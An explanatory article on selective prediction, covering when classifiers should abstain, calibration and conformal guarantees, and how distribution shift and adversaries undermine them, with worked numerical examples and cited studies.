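# Selective prediction under adversarial distribution shift: learning when to abstain without the i.i.d. assumption

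## What do selective prediction, distribution shift and an adversarial sequence mean?

In selective prediction, a machine learning predictor may decline to answer. For example, a program that reads skin photographs can pass a doubtful one to a dermatologist, and a self-driving car can hand control back to the driver in weather that its training data did not include. The aim is a predictor that answers often and is rarely wrong when it does. Theorems that guarantee both usually assume that future inputs come from the same process as the training inputs, each independently of the others. This assumption often fails in practice. Under distribution shift, the process that generates the data changes between training and use. In an adversarial sequence, an opponent picks the inputs one by one and may pick them to cause as many errors as possible. The guarantees that remain possible under these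 conditions depend on what the opponent may do and what counts as a failure.

### Coverage and selective risk

A selective predictor combines an ordinary predictor, which labels every input, with a rule that decides whether to output that label or abstain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write it as a pair (h, g). The classifier h maps an input x to a label, and the function g gives x a confidence score. The pair outputs h(x) if the score reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Users commonly set τ on held-out labelled examples, a step known as calibration.

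Coverage is the share of inputs that the predictor answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. If a predictor receives 1,000 inputs, answers 700 and gets 21 of those wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 21/700, or 3%. Some theorems instead bound the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, which here is 21/1,000, or 2.1%, so it is worth checking which denominator a theorem uses. The target error rate, written α, is the highest selective risk the user will accept. If α is 5%, this predictor meets the target.

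Coverage and selective risk need to be read together. A predictor that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, while one that always answers has full coverage and a selective risk equal to its ordinary error rate. Raising τ usually lowers coverage and improves accuracy, and how much accuracy improves for a given loss of coverage depends on how the scores rank the inputs. Suppose that h would get 900 of the 1,000 inputs right if it answered them all. A perfect score would rank those 900 ahead of the 100 errors, so the predictor could answer up to 900 inputs without a mistake. At 70% coverage, its selective risk would be zero instead of 3%. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference from the perfect ranking the selective classification gap. Rescaling the scores without changing their order does little to close the gap, because the same inputs still come first.

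Rabanser and Papernot credit a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow with introducing the option to abstain, also called the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the version in which errors and abstentions each carry a penalty and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

Current language models differ widely in how often they guess when they could have abstained. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The model works without tools, under instructions to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to a wrong answer. The test's current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong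 answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

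These percentages are hallucination rates, not selective risks. The predictor with 21 errors and 300 abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 21/321, or 6.5%, and a selective risk of 3%. The firm's other figures allow a rough conversion. Artificial Analysis gives the share of correct answers for the two Gemini models. For Claude Opus 5.5, that share follows from the net score of 48, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* bases on correct answers minus wrong ones. The table's entries are approximate because it leaves out partly correct answers.

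| Model | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but almost four times as many wrong ones. Which is the better adviser depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score counts that harm as equal to the benefit of a right answer, which puts Carbon ahead, 54 to 48. A model that never answers scores 0, which would have placed fourth among 36 models when the benchmark appeared in 2025, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

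### Assumptions about the data

All these figures are based on questions whose answers have already been graded, so a guarantee about future questions needs an assumption about where those questions will come from.

The usual assumption is that the examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each one is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Throws of a single die are i.i.d. because the die stays the same and no throw affects the next.

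Many proofs need only exchangeability, which is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. Examples are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but so are some sequences that aren't independent, such as cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck. If the first card is an ace, the chance that the next is also an ace falls from 4 in 52 to 3 in 51, yet "ace, then king" is exactly as likely as "king, then ace". Daily temperatures from January to July are neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable, because orderings with the warm days late are more likely than others.

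Distribution shift comes in two basic forms. Take an app that predicts from the morning's weather whether a bus will be late. In winter more mornings are snowy, but the bus is as likely to be late on a snowy morning as before. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Conditional shift is a change in that relation. It happens if, for example, the city opens a bus lane and snow no longer delays the bus, even though the weather is the same as before.

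The distinction matters a good deal for abstention. A rule that abstains on unfamiliar inputs can respond to a run of strange weather, because the weather is visible in the inputs. After the bus lane opens, the inputs look the same as before, and only from the labels can one tell that the old predictions are no longer accurate. Real changes often mix the two forms.

### Prediction in rounds

Adversarial sequences call for a different set-up, in which learning and prediction take turns. Theorists call it the online protocol. It runs for T rounds, and T is called the horizon. In each round t:

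1. The learner receives an input x_t.
2. The learner outputs a label, or abstains.
3. The learner receives feedback, normally the true label y_t, and may revise its predictions before the next round.

The setting must also specify whether the learner sees the true label after abstaining. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) assumes that it does, and mentions a variant, called censored feedback, in which it does not. Censored feedback is often more realistic, since a doctor who refers a difficult patient elsewhere may never learn the diagnosis. It also makes abstaining worse than it looks, because the learner loses the chance to learn from the case.

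If each x_t is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the protocol is i.i.d. learning with examples arriving one at a time. At the opposite extreme, an adversary chooses every input. An oblivious adversary fixes all the inputs in advance, while an adaptive adversary can base each one on what the learner has done so far. This distinction matters only if the learner uses randomness, because an adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out its responses in advance. An oblivious adversary can't predict a learner's random choices, but an adaptive adversary sees them once they are made and can adjust later inputs.

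The adversary's power over the inputs is separate from its power over the labels. In the realizable case, some rule in the learner's class fits every label, so the adversary may choose difficult inputs but must label them consistently with such a rule. It may have to commit to one rule at the start or, as Goel and colleagues note, may be free to switch rules as long as some rule in the class still fits every label revealed so far. In the agnostic case, no rule in the class is guaranteed to fit every label, because the labels may be noisy or the class may not contain the correct rule.

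With agnostic labels, a learner can't be expected to make few mistakes, because the adversary could label at random. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in the class, chosen in hindsight. If a learner makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and the best rule would have made 350, the regret is 50. With realizable labels, the best rule makes no mistakes, so regret equals the learner's mistake count.

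The most important property of a regret bound is how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. A bound of √T allows 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds, or 1% of them, and 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. A bound of T allows an error in every round, so it rules nothing out. If the learner may abstain, we must also decide how much loss to assign to an abstention. If that loss were zero, a learner could abstain in every round and never do worse than the best rule.

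### Threshold rules on the interval from 0 to 1

The remaining terms describe what a learner knows partway through the sequence and how rich its class of rules is. One small class can illustrate them all. Each input is a blood-test reading between 0 and 1, and its label is 1 for ill or 0 for healthy. The class contains one threshold rule for every number a between 0 and 1, which labels readings of a or more as 1 and readings below a as 0. The learner does not know the true a.

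Suppose a patient with a reading of 0.2 was healthy and one with a reading of 0.7 was ill. The version space is the set of rules in the class that fit every label seen so far. Here it consists of the thresholds above 0.2 and up to 0.7. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which two rules in the version space give different labels. Here it consists of the readings strictly between 0.2 and 0.7. All rules in the version space agree on a reading of 0.1 or 0.9, but on a reading of 0.5 a threshold of 0.4 gives label 1 and a threshold of 0.6 gives label 0.

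This gives a selective predictor that answers where the surviving rules agree and abstains where they differ. If the labels are realizable, it cannot make a mistake, because the true rule is always among the survivors. Its coverage depends on how the readings are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the interval, it answers half of them. If the next patient has a reading of 0.5 and is healthy, the disagreement region shrinks to the readings between 0.5 and 0.7, and coverage rises to 80%. An adversary who keeps choosing readings inside the region can still push coverage down to zero until the region disappears. With agnostic labels, the scheme can fail completely because the version space can become empty. For example, no threshold fits both an ill patient at 0.4 and a healthy patient at 0.6.

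Theorists measure the richness of a class by how many inputs it can label in every possible way. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for each way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some rule in the class produces that assignment. Thresholds shatter the single reading 0.5, because a threshold of 0.4 labels it 1 and a threshold of 0.6 labels it 0. They cannot shatter two readings, say 0.3 and 0.6, because labeling 0.3 as 1 and 0.6 as 0 would require a threshold that is both at or below 0.3 and above 0.6.

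The VC dimension of a class, written d and named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A richer class, whose rules give label 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, has VC dimension 2. It can label any two readings in all four ways, but with three readings it cannot give label 1 to the outer two and 0 to the one between them.

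When the inputs are i.i.d. and the labels realizable, the number of mistakes typically scales with the VC dimension, which is low for thresholds, so they are about as easy to learn as a class can be. When an adversary picks the inputs, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner for the class. Goel and colleagues point out that this dimension is infinite for thresholds.

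## Why are guarantees for abstaining classifiers usually proved for i.i.d. data?

The two standard approaches to proving that a selective predictor is reliable both assume i.i.d. data, but for different purposes. The first calibrates a confidence threshold on held-out labelled examples, and needs the assumption to bound the error rate. The second answers only where every rule that fits the training data gives the same label. If the labels contain no noise, this approach needs the assumption only to show that abstentions are rare.

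### Calibrating a confidence threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a trained classifier and a score that ranks inputs by confidence. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk, looks for a threshold at which the selective risk is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the chance of drawing a held-out sample so unrepresentative that the guarantee is false. In outline, this method and its successors work as follows:

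1. Rank the held-out examples by confidence.
2. For each candidate threshold, take the examples that reach it, which form the top part (the prefix) of the ranking, and count the errors among them.
3. Turn the count into an upper confidence bound, a number that the true selective risk exceeds only with a small, known probability.
4. Make that probability smaller if there are more thresholds to try.
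5. Of the thresholds whose bound is at most α, use the loosest, because it has the highest coverage.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, using about 25,000 held-out images. They counted an answer as correct if the true category was among the network's top five guesses. The method guaranteed with probability 99.9% that the error rate would be at most 2%. On separate test images, the predictor answered 59% and got 1.9% of those wrong.

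Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested choosing the loosest threshold whose observed error rate is at most α, without a confidence bound. They used synthetic data with 200 calibration examples and a target of 5%. The error rate on new data from the same source exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were, because the search favours thresholds that accept few errors in the calibration data by luck. Rules with a proper confidence bound never exceeded the target in these trials, but at 5% they answered fewer than 1% of the inputs.

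### Where the calibration proof uses the assumption

The proof has five steps, and three of them depend on how the data arise.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The accepted calibration examples are independent draws from the distribution of accepted inputs | i.i.d. calibration data |
| Given how many examples the rule accepts, the number of errors has a binomial distribution | i.i.d. calibration data |
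| The true selective risk exceeds its bound with probability at most δ′ | Only the previous step |
| If there are k thresholds, the chance that any of the k bounds fails is at most kδ′ | Nothing: this holds for any k events |
| Future answered inputs have the same error rate | Future data from the same distribution |

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) explains the binomial step. Each calibration example is either rejected, accepted and correct, or accepted and wrong, and the three probabilities are the same for every example. If the examples are also independent, the number of errors among the accepted ones follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of one biased coin. Without independence, the calculation could treat ten nearly identical photographs of one patient as ten pieces of evidence,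 although they provide little more information than one.

The binomial step also requires the threshold to be chosen without looking at the labels used to test it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method doesn't quite meet this condition. It finds the threshold by binary search, trying about 15 candidates for 25,000 examples and choosing each one based on whether the last one passed. Their proof sketch treats the candidates as fixed in advance. This gap is easy to fix. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses one part of the calibration data to choose a grid of thresholds and another to test them. Zhou and Wang instead divide δ by the number of calibration examples, which allows for every possible prefix.

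How much data this takes depends on the confidence bound. Suppose there are 200 calibration examples, δ is 0.1 and the target is 10%. Each of the 200 candidate thresholds then gets a failure probability of 0.1/200, or 0.0005. If the true selective risk were b, the chance of seeing no errors among k accepted examples would be (1 − b)^k. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of b at which this chance falls to 0.0005. For the bound to be at most 10%, k must satisfy

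0.9^k ≤ 0.0005, or k ≥ ln(2000) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 72.1.

So 73 accepted examples are enough if the classifier makes no errors on them. One error raises the requirement to 96. With a single threshold fixed in advance, only 22 accepted examples without an error would be needed.

A common alternative is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(2000)/(2k)) to the observed error rate. Getting the margin down to 10% takes about 380 accepted examples. With only 200, this bound cannot certify an error rate of 10% even for a classifier that makes no errors. At a target of 5%, it needs about 1,520 accepted examples, compared with 149 for the previous bound. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it allows for as much random variation as an error rate of 50% would produce, and a low error rate produces much less.

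A bound on selective risk does not guarantee any coverage, because the predictor always abstains if no threshold passes. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore adds a separate lower bound on the probability of answering. This bound is another binomial calculation. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts 73 of 200 examples, coverage is at least 31% with 95% confidence. The calculation again requires i.i.d. data, and Yu and Liu claim no protection against distribution shift.

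### The conformal version

Conformal methods can often assume exchangeability instead of independence. Their basic argument is about ranks. If 200 labelled examples and one new one are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 201 places in a ranking. More generally, if we know the 201 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to be the new one.

Conformal risk control uses this to limit an expected loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof. For example, suppose we want wrong answers on at most 5% of all inputs, including those on which the predictor abstains. The method counts wrong answers among the 200 calibration examples, adds one in case the new answer is wrong too, and divides by 201. It then uses the loosest threshold at which the result is at most 5%. This allows up to nine wrong answers on the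 calibration examples, because (9 + 1)/201 is just under 5% and (10 + 1)/201 is over.

Suppose we knew all 201 labels and chose the loosest threshold that gives at most ten wrong answers, the "full-data threshold". If we leave out any one example and apply the method to the other 200, the resulting threshold gives at most nine wrong answers on those 200, and so at most ten on all 201. It therefore can't be looser than the full-data threshold. A stricter threshold never creates a wrong answer, so the left-out example can get a wrong answer only if the full-data threshold also gets it wrong. That happens for at most ten of the 201 examples, so by exchangeability the chance that the new example is one of them is at most 10/201.

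This bounds the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, whereas selective risk is the share of answered inputs that do. A predictor that answered 5% of inputs and got every one wrong would still meet a 10% bound. To control selective risk, we can score each abstention 0, each right answer −α and each wrong answer 1 − α. If the predictor sometimes answers, its selective risk is at most α exactly when its expected score is at most zero. With α = 10%, nine right answers offset one wrong one.

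A stricter threshold can now make the score worse by removing correct answers that offset a wrong one, so the proof no longer holds. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with i.i.d. data in which the error rate at the loosest threshold that passes such a test on the calibration data exceeds the target.

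Angelopoulos' solution is to measure how far the chosen threshold moves when one example is removed. If it moves by at most K places in the ranking, the expected score exceeds zero by at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples and E[K] is the average of K. With 1,000 ImageNet images and a target accuracy of 90%, he estimated the excess at 0.006, and the accuracy without any correction was just under 90%. But he made this estimate by resampling the calibration data, which has no general finite-sample guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that the effect on selective risk is the excess divided by the coverage, so at 10% coverage, an excess of 0.006 becomes six percentage points.

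Wang and colleagues get an explicit guarantee by starting from a threshold known to be safe by some margin. Suppose the target selective risk is 10% and a threshold accepts 60% of inputs with a selective risk of 5%. Its expected score is 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.10), or −0.03. Their method may loosen the threshold by up to h more places in the ranking. The new input lands in one of those places with probability at most h/(n + 1), which adds at most 0.9 to the score. With 1,000 calibration examples, h can therefore be as large as 33 without using up the 0.03 margin. The rank argument needs only exchangeability, but the guarantee needs i.i.d. data because it must also bound the chance that the starting threshold looks unsafe on the calibration sample.

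Bai and Jin (2026) assume only exchangeability in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. For each new input they compute an e-value, in this case a non-negative number E whose product with the unknown loss L has expected value at most 1. If the predictor answers only when E is at least 1/α, the loss it incurs is never more than α·L·E, so the expected loss is at most α. This bound again averages the loss over all inputs. For batches of inputs, they also control the average loss per answered input, counting a batch with no answers as zero. This second quantity equals the first in a batch of one and comes close to selective risk only in large batches.

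Many conformal guarantees, including that of conformal risk control, also hold only on average over possible calibration samples, while a user has only one. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example with sets of labels that should contain the true label at least 90% of the time. With 500 i.i.d. calibration examples, there is a 48% chance of drawing a sample that gives a true error rate above 10%. The binomial certificate is stronger in this respect because, with probability 1 − δ, it holds for the sample actually drawn.

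### How selection can break exchangeability

Even if all the data are exchangeable, the inputs that a predictor answers may not be. For example, there might be four calibration inputs and one new input, all with different confidence scores, and the threshold for answering might be the second-highest calibration score. Two calibration inputs then meet the threshold. If the new input also meets it, the least confident of the three is always the calibration input whose score is the threshold. If the three were exchangeable, the new input would be the least confident a third of the time.

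Here the asymmetry happens to be harmless, because the classifier tends to be more confident on the new input than on the accepted calibration inputs. It becomes dangerous when labels help set the threshold. The accepted calibration examples then contain few errors partly because the threshold was chosen to exclude their errors, and the new input's label was not used in that choice.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) prove in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that selection preserves exchangeability if the rule treats all inputs, including the new one, symmetrically. In the example, we could accept the two most confident of all five inputs, so each of the five would have the same chance of selection. We can do this without the new input's label because the rule uses only confidence scores. However, the threshold has to be recomputed for every new input.

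Xu and colleagues also offer a version that sets its thresholds once, from the calibration data alone. It assumes i.i.d. data instead of relying on exchangeability among the selected examples, and it uses confidence bounds for the probability of answering and for the loss. In their experiments on photographs and retinal scans, the two versions performed almost identically, so the symmetric version's weaker assumption adds computing time without reducing accuracy.

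### Answering only where the rules agree

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyzes the approach illustrated earlier with blood-test thresholds. In the realizable case, its predictions are never wrong, because it predicts only when a set of rules all agree, and the true rule is always in that set.

This argument doesn't use probability. Every answer is correct as long as one rule in the class labels all the data, even if the training examples are a biased selection and the test inputs come from a different hospital or an adversary. Covariate shift therefore can't cause errors, but conditional shift can, because the old labels may rule out the new true rule.

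I.i.d. data provide coverage, though exchangeability is enough for blood-test thresholds. Suppose the predictor has seen m labelled readings, some healthy and some ill. If a new reading falls in the disagreement region, it is either the highest healthy reading or the lowest ill one among all m + 1. At most two readings qualify, and each reading is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of abstaining is at most 2/(m + 1). With 199 labelled readings, this bound is 1%.

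For a general class with a finite number of rules, |F|, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If there are fewer possible inputs than rules, the number of inputs can replace |F| in the bound. The derivation of the bound starts with any set of rules that disagree with one another on at least a share ε of inputs. If the version space is exactly this set, coverage is at most 1 − ε.

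1. A single training example falls where all rules in the set agree with probability at most 1 − ε. This step uses the fact that every example comes from the same distribution.
2. All m training examples do so with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Here the proof needs independence.
3. If any example falls elsewhere, at least one rule in the set gets its label wrong and drops out of the version space. This is pure logic.
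4. There are at most 2^|F| sets of rules, so the chance that the version space is any set with this much disagreement is at most 2^|F| · (1 − ε)^m. This adds up probabilities and assumes nothing about the data.

Since (1 − ε)^m is at most e^(−εm), setting 2^|F| · e^(−εm) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. To apply it to future inputs, we must again assume that they come from the training distribution.

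With 100 rules, 1,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the predictor answers at least 93% of inputs. With 1,000 rules, it is guaranteed to answer only 30%. The corresponding error bound for learning without abstention grows only with the logarithm of |F|. The difference comes from requiring every answer to be correct, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that it is largely unavoidable. Any predictor that answers where two rules in the version space disagree risks an error, because either rule could be the true one. El-Yaniv and Wiener also construct classes for which the coverage bound is nearly the best possible.

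For infinite classes, even i.i.d. data may not be enough for a useful coverage guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which straight lines separate two groups of points in the plane. The groups lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true line runs between them. However many points the learner has seen, a new point almost always sticks out slightly beyond the straight segment joining its neighbours on the arc. Some line therefore fits all the training labels but puts the new point on the wrong side, so the predictor abstains with probability 1. This happens even though the class has VC dimension 3, which is low enough for ordinary learning to work well. The result depends on the shape of the distribution, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a useful coverage guarantee for inputs drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters.

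### What noisy labels change

One wrong training label can remove the true rule from the version space, and the remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer. A natural remedy is to keep every rule whose training error is close to the lowest, and to answer only where those rules agree.

Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* shows that, in this setting, a predictor that can abstain can still perform as well as the best rule in the class on the inputs it answers, even though the best rule is unknown. The share of inputs it rejects shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how much nearly optimal rules differ from one another. The exact method is computationally hard because it requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data, so their practical algorithm only approximates it.

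If 10% of labels are random errors, even the best rule will disagree with some of them, so a classifier that matches the best rule can still be wrong. Noise also makes the accuracy guarantee depend on i.i.d. data. The best rule remains a candidate only if its error rate on the sample is close to its true error rate, and a biased or adversarial sample could make it look worse than other rules. The disagreement approach therefore loses its main advantage, which was that its answers could be trusted on inputs from any source.

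Without the i.i.d. assumption, a past error rate may not predict future errors. A predictor with a certified selective risk of 3% still makes some mistakes, and an adversary who finds an input it gets wrong can submit that input repeatedly. Every answer will then be wrong, even though the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. A guarantee of few abstentions also loses its meaning, because coverage is a probability under some distribution, and an adversary can pick inputs from the disagreement region however rare they were in training.

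## What breaks when the data change after calibration?

Calibration sets a threshold from past data, and that threshold stays fixed when the data change. The share of difficult inputs can grow, confidence scores can stop matching difficulty, the correct labels can change, and an attacker can tamper with the inputs. In each case, the predictor may answer about as often as before but with a higher error rate. The standard repair, reweighting the old examples to resemble the new inputs, helps with only some of these failures.

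### A different mix of easy and hard inputs

Suppose a diagnostic program reads scans from two kinds of machine. At the chosen threshold, 2% of its answers are wrong on scans from newer machines and 25% on scans from older ones. If newer machines produce 90% of the scans it answers, its selective risk is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25% = 4.3%,

which meets a target of 5%. Then a hospital adopts the program where older machines produce 60% of the answered scans. The selective risk there is

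0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 25% = 15.8%.

The threshold and the program's accuracy on each kind of machine have not changed. The original certificate was correct, but it applied to an average over the old mix of machines, in which the older ones had little weight.

Zhou and Wang measured how often certified thresholds exceed their target error rate after this kind of change. They simulated six groups of inputs that differed in how common errors were and in how well the scores identified them. In some trials, they mixed all six groups in both the calibration and the test data. In others, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The certificates allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the target error rate. With mixed groups, the thresholds exceeded it in at most 1% of trials, but with unseen groups they did so in 9% to 30%, depending on the target and the confidence bound. Coverage changed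 too little to reveal these failures. With an exact binomial bound and a 10% target, the share of trials that exceeded the target rose from zero to 27%, while average coverage fell only from 64% to 62%.

In tests on real data, the overruns came from particular groups. One task was to detect AI-generated images after calibrating on four image generators and testing on three others. At a 20% target, the certified rule exceeded the target in only 6% of trials, which is within the 10% allowance. But the outcome depended almost entirely on which generators were used for testing. The rule never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, failed in 21% of trials with two of them, and failed every time with all three. A random choice of three generators out of seven includes all three hardest only once in 35 times, so the 6% average understates the risk for a user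 whose images come from those three. In a second task, detecting faulty machines by their sound, one machine type (valves) accounted for essentially all the overruns.

As a cautious fix, Zhou and Wang also computed a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest one everywhere. In the simulation with a 10% target, overruns fell from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The hardest group determines the threshold for all the others, and each group has only its own calibration examples to support a certificate. The method still gives no guarantee for a new group harder than any in the calibration data.

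Giving each group its own threshold would spare the easy groups, provided that the predictor can tell which group an input belongs to, but it can require a lot of data. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much for a 10% target, a true selective risk of 5% and a 5% chance that any certificate is false. A single group needs 179 accepted calibration examples to have an 80% chance of obtaining its certificate. With 50 groups, each needs 450, because the certificates share the 5% failure probability. That is manageable, but if the true selective risk is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 examples, or about 670,000 in total. The number of groups matters much less than how close the true selective risk is to the target.

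### Confidence that no longer tracks difficulty

A classifier that loses accuracy after a shift can remain a reliable selective predictor if its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Suppose its accuracy over all inputs falls from 90% to 70%. With a perfect ranking, it could still answer 70% of inputs without an error. If the scores carried no information about which answers were correct, 30% of its answers would be wrong at any threshold.

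Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-10C, which contains small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, each at five levels of severity. They also used Camelyon17, which contains tissue images for detecting cancer, with test images from a different hospital than the training images. The selective classification gap (the shortfall from a perfect ranking) grew as the shift became more severe, and they conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. Part of this growth would occur even if the scores ranked inputs as well as before, because more errors create more chances to rank an error above a correct prediction.

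A third experiment used points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each label. Rabanser and Papernot sheared, rotated or moved the test points and kept their labels. This puts some points far inside the region that the classifier assigns to the other label, where its confidence is likely to be high. Rabanser and Papernot call these changes covariate shifts, but moving a point while keeping its label can also change which label is more likely at a given position.

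Pure covariate shift would not damage an ideal confidence score. A classifier's confidence is typically the largest probability it gives to any label. Heng and Soh (2025) prove in *Know When to Abstain* that this score ranks inputs optimally if, for every input, it equals the chance that the answer is correct, meaning that no other rule accepts the same share of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Under covariate shift, a fixed classifier's chance of being right on a given input stays the same, so the ranking remains optimal. If the classifier answered only when its confidence was at least 95%, a user could expect at most 5% of its answers to be wrong on any mix of inputs.

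Real confidence scores are at best correct on average. Suppose that 90% of the inputs with a confidence of 95% are familiar and 10% are unusual, and that the model has a 99% chance of answering a familiar input correctly but only a 60% chance for an unusual one. About 95% of its answers to these inputs are then correct, which matches the score. If the two kinds of input become equally common, only about 80% of the answers will be correct.

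Heng and Soh propose scores that compare an input's distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. In their tests on images and text under covariate shift, these scores outperformed existing ones. Better scores let a classifier give more correct answers for the same number of wrong ones, but they do not bound its error rate.

A shift can also leave the ranking intact but make the scale of the scores wrong. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods that predict a range for a quantity such as the strength of concrete, where the range should contain the true value 95% of the time. On data like the training data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% on each of seven datasets. On concrete older than any in the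 training data, engines with a new type of fault, and other comparably severe shifts, the 11 methods that always gave a finite range captured the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

These methods included ensembles, which combine several models. Ensembles still gave wider ranges to inputs with larger errors, but the ranges were too narrow overall. A threshold set on the old data would therefore accept too many inputs, even though the ensembles ranked them correctly. Careful tuning did not help either. The improvements that Lawal and colleagues found on held-out data from the old distribution had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under severe shift.

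### Correct labels that change

Some shifts change the labels without clearly changing the inputs. Priye and colleagues used requests to a virtual assistant to study one shift that shows clearly in the inputs and one that does not. A classifier had to identify what the user wanted, and some requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of its categories. The target selective risk was 10%.

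In the calibration pool, 6.25% of requests were out of scope. When that share rose to 30%, the old threshold gave a selective risk of 24.7%. This is a label-prior shift, in which some labels become more common but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. The shift also changes how likely a given input is to be out of scope. A request whose wording is equally common among in-scope and out-of-scope requests used to be out of scope 6.25% of the time, and now it is 30%. More of the inputs also look out of scope, which provides some evidence of the shift and makes it possible to correct for it by reweighting.

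Priye and colleagues simulated conditional shift by turning a fraction of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Correcting for this shift therefore requires recalibrating on new labels.

| Change | Repair | Selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Exact weights | 6.5% | 46% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Estimated weights | 13.3% | 69% |
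| Conditional shift, severity 5% | New labels | 8.7% | 52% |
| Conditional shift, severity 10% | New labels | No answers | 0% |

Exact weights bring the error rate under label-prior shift back within the target, but estimated weights do not. For the conditional shift, new labels work at 5% severity but roughly halve coverage. At 10% severity, no run produced a certificate. A stricter threshold helps little against this shift because the new errors occur among the most confident answers, and at 10% severity these errors alone are enough to reach the target error rate.

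New labels help only once someone knows they are needed. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and tracked two signals at 40 checkpoints. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Detection is slow because it requires many labelled answers. Suppose the selective risk rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 540 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the operator labels one answer in 20, the predictor will have given almost 11,000 answers by then. An operator who tests repeatedly must make each test stricter, which requires even more labels. In many applications the labels also arrive late, for example when a diagnosis can be confirmed only by a biopsy weeks later.

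### Attacks on the confidence score

The changes described so far can happen without anyone intending them. An attacker can do more damage with smaller changes by targeting the rule that determines when the model answers.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) describes an attack with the most direct aim, which is to find an input that the predictor both accepts and gets wrong. The attack alters an image until the classifier's probability for one wrong label is close to 1, which makes that label the prediction and raises the confidence in it.

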